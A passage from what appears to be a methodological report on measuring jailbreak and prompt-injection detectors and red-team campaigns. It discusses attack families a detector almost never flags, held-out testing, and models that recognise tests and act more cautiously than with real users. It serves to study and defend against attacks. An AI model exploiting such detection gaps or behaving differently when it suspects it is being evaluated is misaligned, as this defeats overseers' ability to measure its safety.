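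| Model | Average detection over 12 families | Detection of the weakest family | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.0% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 | 74.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 60.8% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

On three of the four models, MTK flagged the weakest family less often than it flagged harmless messages. An attacker without inside knowledge could find this gap by trying each of the 12 families once.

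The 0.2% for Llama 3 comes from 500 prompts that all make the same underlying request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of them with the attack's added text and 96.9% without it, so the gap isn't specific to one request.

A second detector can help even if its average detection rate is low. A simple test of how unusual the text looks caught only 23.3% of attacks on Llama 3 across the 12 families, but it caught all 500 prompts from the family that MTK missed. Running both would detect at least 40% of the attacks in every family, with a false-positive rate of up to 8%. When attackers can choose which family to use, the operator should compare defences by the detection rate for the family each one detects least often, not by the average across families.

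### Stating what the test estimates

Figures such as 86% and 11% mean little without a description of the attacks they refer to. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic threat model for this purpose. It has three parts:

- A success criterion, which determines for any request and response whether the response is a real failure.
- A distribution of goals, which gives the relative frequency of the harmful requests that attackers want answered.
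- The conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target itself or only on a similar model.

These parts and a rule for combining repeated tries define the attack success probability, which is the estimand in statistical terms. A test estimates it using imperfect substitutes for two parts, with a judge in place of the success criterion and a list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals.

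For an email assistant, the estimand might be the probability that one email makes the assistant send a message its user didn't request. This probability would apply to attackers who have read the published attack methods but can't see the detector's verdicts, and whose goals occur in the same proportions as in last year's reported incidents. If real attackers can see the verdicts, the team has estimated the wrong quantity, and more attempts under the original conditions won't correct the error.

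A precise definition of an undesirable response can also be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, and the results would still not measure safety.

An overall detection rate needs the same kind of statement, but about whether attacks are flagged instead of whether they succeed. The statement must also specify the distribution of attack difficulties. If attackers choose their attacks, the team can't set this distribution freely, because it follows from the attackers' goals and from what the conditions allow them to do.

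### Test prompts and real traffic

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. A neural network that compares meanings gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the user queries, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

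This comparison shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, which is unsurprising for prompts written as attacks. Kaur points out that such benchmarks could still be very close to what real attackers send. Testing that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

A clean result puts no limit on the real success rate unless we assume something about how the test relates to real traffic. Suppose one type of request always succeeds and makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts a benchmark draws from, but half of all real attacks. A test of 520 prompts would miss it 99.5% of the time, although half of the real attacks would succeed.

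The team can put an upper bound on the real success rate by assuming that no type of attack is more than $c$ times as common in real use as in the test. The real rate is then at most $c$ times the rate for the test's population. With $c = 10$, the upper bound of 0.57% after 520 failures becomes 5.7%. The team has to justify its choice of $c$ with evidence about attackers, because the test results contain no information about it.

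The harmless cases must also resemble real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless messages, depending on the model. On Llama 3, the average detection rate was 93.3% with this threshold but fell to the 74.2% in the table when the threshold was set on real users' messages. The higher rate therefore depended on a threshold that would have produced too many false alarms in real use.

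### Beyond the tested difficulties

Suppose a red team has tested attacks with difficulties from 3 to 9. The detector misses half of the attacks at difficulty 6 and 10% at difficulty 4. The operator wants to know what fraction it will miss at difficulty 0, where most real attacks are. Difficulty 0 is three times as far from difficulty 6 as difficulty 4 is.

The logistic and normal curves that pass through both known points are hard to tell apart over the tested range, but they give very different miss probabilities at difficulty 0. On the logistic curve, a 10% miss probability is −2.197 in log-odds, and tripling that gives −6.59, or a miss probability of 0.14%. On the normal curve, 10% is −1.28 standard deviations, and tripling that gives −3.84, or a miss probability of 0.006%. If a million such attacks arrive in a year, the expected number of misses is about 1,370 under the logistic curve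 and about 60 under the normal curve.

The usual confidence bounds don't include this uncertainty, because they assume a particular form for the curve. To distinguish the two curves, the team would have to test at difficulty 0. In 2,000 attempts there, the logistic curve predicts 2.7 misses on average and the normal curve predicts 0.1. The probability of no misses would be 6% under the logistic curve and 89% under the normal curve.

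Both curves could also be wrong because neither includes a lapse rate, the share of even the easiest attacks that the detector misses. If that rate is 1%, the operator should expect about 10,000 misses in a million attacks. A team that can't test at the difficulty in question should report the range of estimates from several plausible curves, or limit its claim to the difficulties it tested.

### Whether the red team could have found a weakness

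When a red team fails to break a system, either the system is robust or the red team isn't good enough. A positive control helps distinguish these explanations. The term comes from laboratory science, where researchers check a test on a sample they know contains what it should detect. In red-teaming, the same team attacks a system with a known weakness, using the same methods and budget. If the team fails there too, its failure against the real target is little evidence of safety.

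Kaur measures how well a campaign distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones by its discrimination:

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

Here $q_1$ is the probability that the campaign breaks an unsafe system, and $q_0$ is the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. The result is in bits, and each bit from a failed campaign halves the odds that the system is unsafe. With the rates from the earlier illustration, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. If $q_0$ is also 0.9, a failed campaign provides no bits, because it is equally likely with either kind of system.

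The estimate of $q_1$ from the positive control can be quite uncertain. If the team breaks the weak system in nine of ten independent campaigns, the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ is 0.61. If $q_1$ is 0.61 and $q_0$ is still 0.1, a failed campaign provides only 1.2 bits and divides the odds by 2.3 instead of nine. The team also needs to estimate $q_0$ from systems it has other reasons to consider acceptable. An upper bound on $q_0$ gives a lower bound on the discrimination.

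A model with no safeguards is a poor control, because almost any red team can break it and doing so shows little about the team's ability to find a subtle flaw. An earlier version of the target, with a flaw that the developer has since fixed, is a better control. The red-teamers shouldn't know which version they are attacking, or they may try harder on the one they expect to break.

A security test should seek out the strongest attackers that the threat model allows. In crack inspection, by contrast, the Department of Defense calls it unacceptable to test only the best inspector, since ordinary inspectors will do the work in service. That rule still applies to the people who review a detector's flags, because they are part of the defence, as inspectors are. Applying it to attackers would hide the main danger. Suppose that 20 of 21 potential attackers each have a 2% chance of breaking the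 system and one has a 60% chance. The average is under 5%, and a random sample of three would leave out the best attacker 86% of the time. If that attacker publishes a working attack, all the others can use it.

### Attack families left out of the test

Attackers will also use methods that didn't exist when the developers built the detector. A team can estimate how well it will catch them by leaving one family of attacks out of the detector's training data and testing on that family alone.

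In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this idea to probes that detect attacks, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text with about 105,000 samples. With the usual method, which puts samples from every dataset in both training and test data, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

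The gap may arise partly because detectors learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for these tests, leaving 17. Of these, 11 contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier that identifies a sample's source can often infer the right label. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that depended most on particular datasets hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the gap.

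Results on held-out datasets also varied greatly. For the six sources that contained only attacks, the detection rates on Llama 3.1 8B were 43%, 56%, 71%, 79%, 91% and 99%. If a seventh source were a random draw from the same population, its detection rate would have a one in seven chance of being below 43%. An attacker who looks for a method that the detector misses would make a worse result more likely. Fomin, too, cautions that holding out datasets doesn't test a detector against people who are trying to evade it.

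*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Across four attack families, each held out in turn, it caught 99.98% of attacks on average and had no false positives. All four families have the same goal, which may make a new one easier to recognise. Four families is also a small sample, even with about 1,000 attacks in each. If a detector passes on all four, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar families it would fail on is still 53%.

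Adding examples of a missed attack family to a detector's data can improve detection of that family but weaken detection of others. MTK compares each message with a reference set of harmful and harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful prompts with examples resembling the family MTK missed on Llama 3. Detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't improve detection of the target family. A developer who adds a new attack to a detector's data should therefore retest all the old families.

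### Updated models

A test result applies to the version the team tested. The Department of Defense warns that any software difference between testing and service could make a detection curve unfit for use. AI developers often replace a model within months, and they may change the system around it more often.

An average detection rate can be misleading after a model update. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, successive generations of Meta's models, MTK's average detection rate rose from 57.0% to 74.2%. The rate for one attack family rose from 3.4% to 75.2%, but the rate for another fell from 11.4% to 0.2%. An operator who checked only the average would conclude that the detector worked better on the new model and would miss that attackers now had an almost undetectable option. Differences between unrelated models can be even larger. Fomin's method caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset on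 Llama 3.1 8B and none of them on Qwen 3.5 2B.

Changes that seem minor can also affect detection. On Mistral, detection of one family ranged from 0% to 100% across random redraws of MTK's reference set, with the model and test prompts unchanged. The operator should treat such reference data as part of the version.

To measure the effect of an update, the team can run the same attacks on both versions and add one term to the regression:

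$$\operatorname{logit} P = \beta_0 - \beta_1 d + \gamma u$$

$u$ is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. If $\gamma$ is −1, the odds of detection fall by 63% at every difficulty. On the worked curve, this reduces d90 by 1/0.691, or 1.4 points, from 1.8 to 0.4. The equation assumes that the update affects all attacks equally, which the Llama results contradict. The team should therefore estimate $\gamma$ separately for each family as well. It should also include some new attacks, since the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

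Attackers' tools also improve. On AISI's test network, a newer model broke in much faster than its predecessor. An old test result can therefore overstate how well a defence works now, even if the defence hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise a test

The Department of Defense warns against letting inspectors become familiar with the test specimens, because inspectors in service will not have seen the parts before. An AI model may similarly recognise a test and behave more cautiously than it would with a real user.

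Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, describe how AISI measured whether two successive Claude models recognised tests. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A team that only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, likewise assess both a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and its propensity to do so.

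If a model recognises a fraction $g$ of test attacks as tests and resists all of those, the observed success rate is $(1-g)$ times the rate for attacks that it doesn't recognise. If $g$ is 45.5%, a real success rate of 2% would appear as 1.1%. In that case, 520 attempts without a success would provide only as much evidence as about 283 unrecognised attempts, which raises the upper bound on the real success rate from 0.57% to 1.05%. If $g$ is 95%, the test would understate the success rate by a factor of 20. These figures assume that recognition has the largest possible effect on the model's behaviour and that the model never mistakes a real attack for a test.

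The evidence on whether evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that awareness stated in a model's reasoning had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes the link between awareness and refusal in Qwen3-32B as only a correlation that is uneven across prompts.

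Anthropic tested the effect directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations associated with recognising a test. This modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse, according to a passage of the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be less safe in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would do this with real attackers too.

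Teams can't yet rely on a model's activations to tell whether it recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. None of the three kinds of method they used to read its activations predicted the symbol consistently better than chance.

The symbol appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, but in only 5.0% of responses to HarmBench's harmful requests. If the symbol accurately marked when the model recognized a test, recognition could have lowered the observed success rate on HarmBench by at most about 5 percentage points. Other models may differ, so a team can't apply this figure to the model it is testing.

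A positive control can also mislead if the real target recognises the test but the weak reference system doesn't, because the red team's success against the reference then overstates its chance of finding the same weakness in the target. To reduce this risk, the team can embed its attacks in realistic conversations and give both systems the same surroundings. It can also ask each system afterwards whether the interaction was a test, and compare the answers with how often that system calls a real conversation a test.
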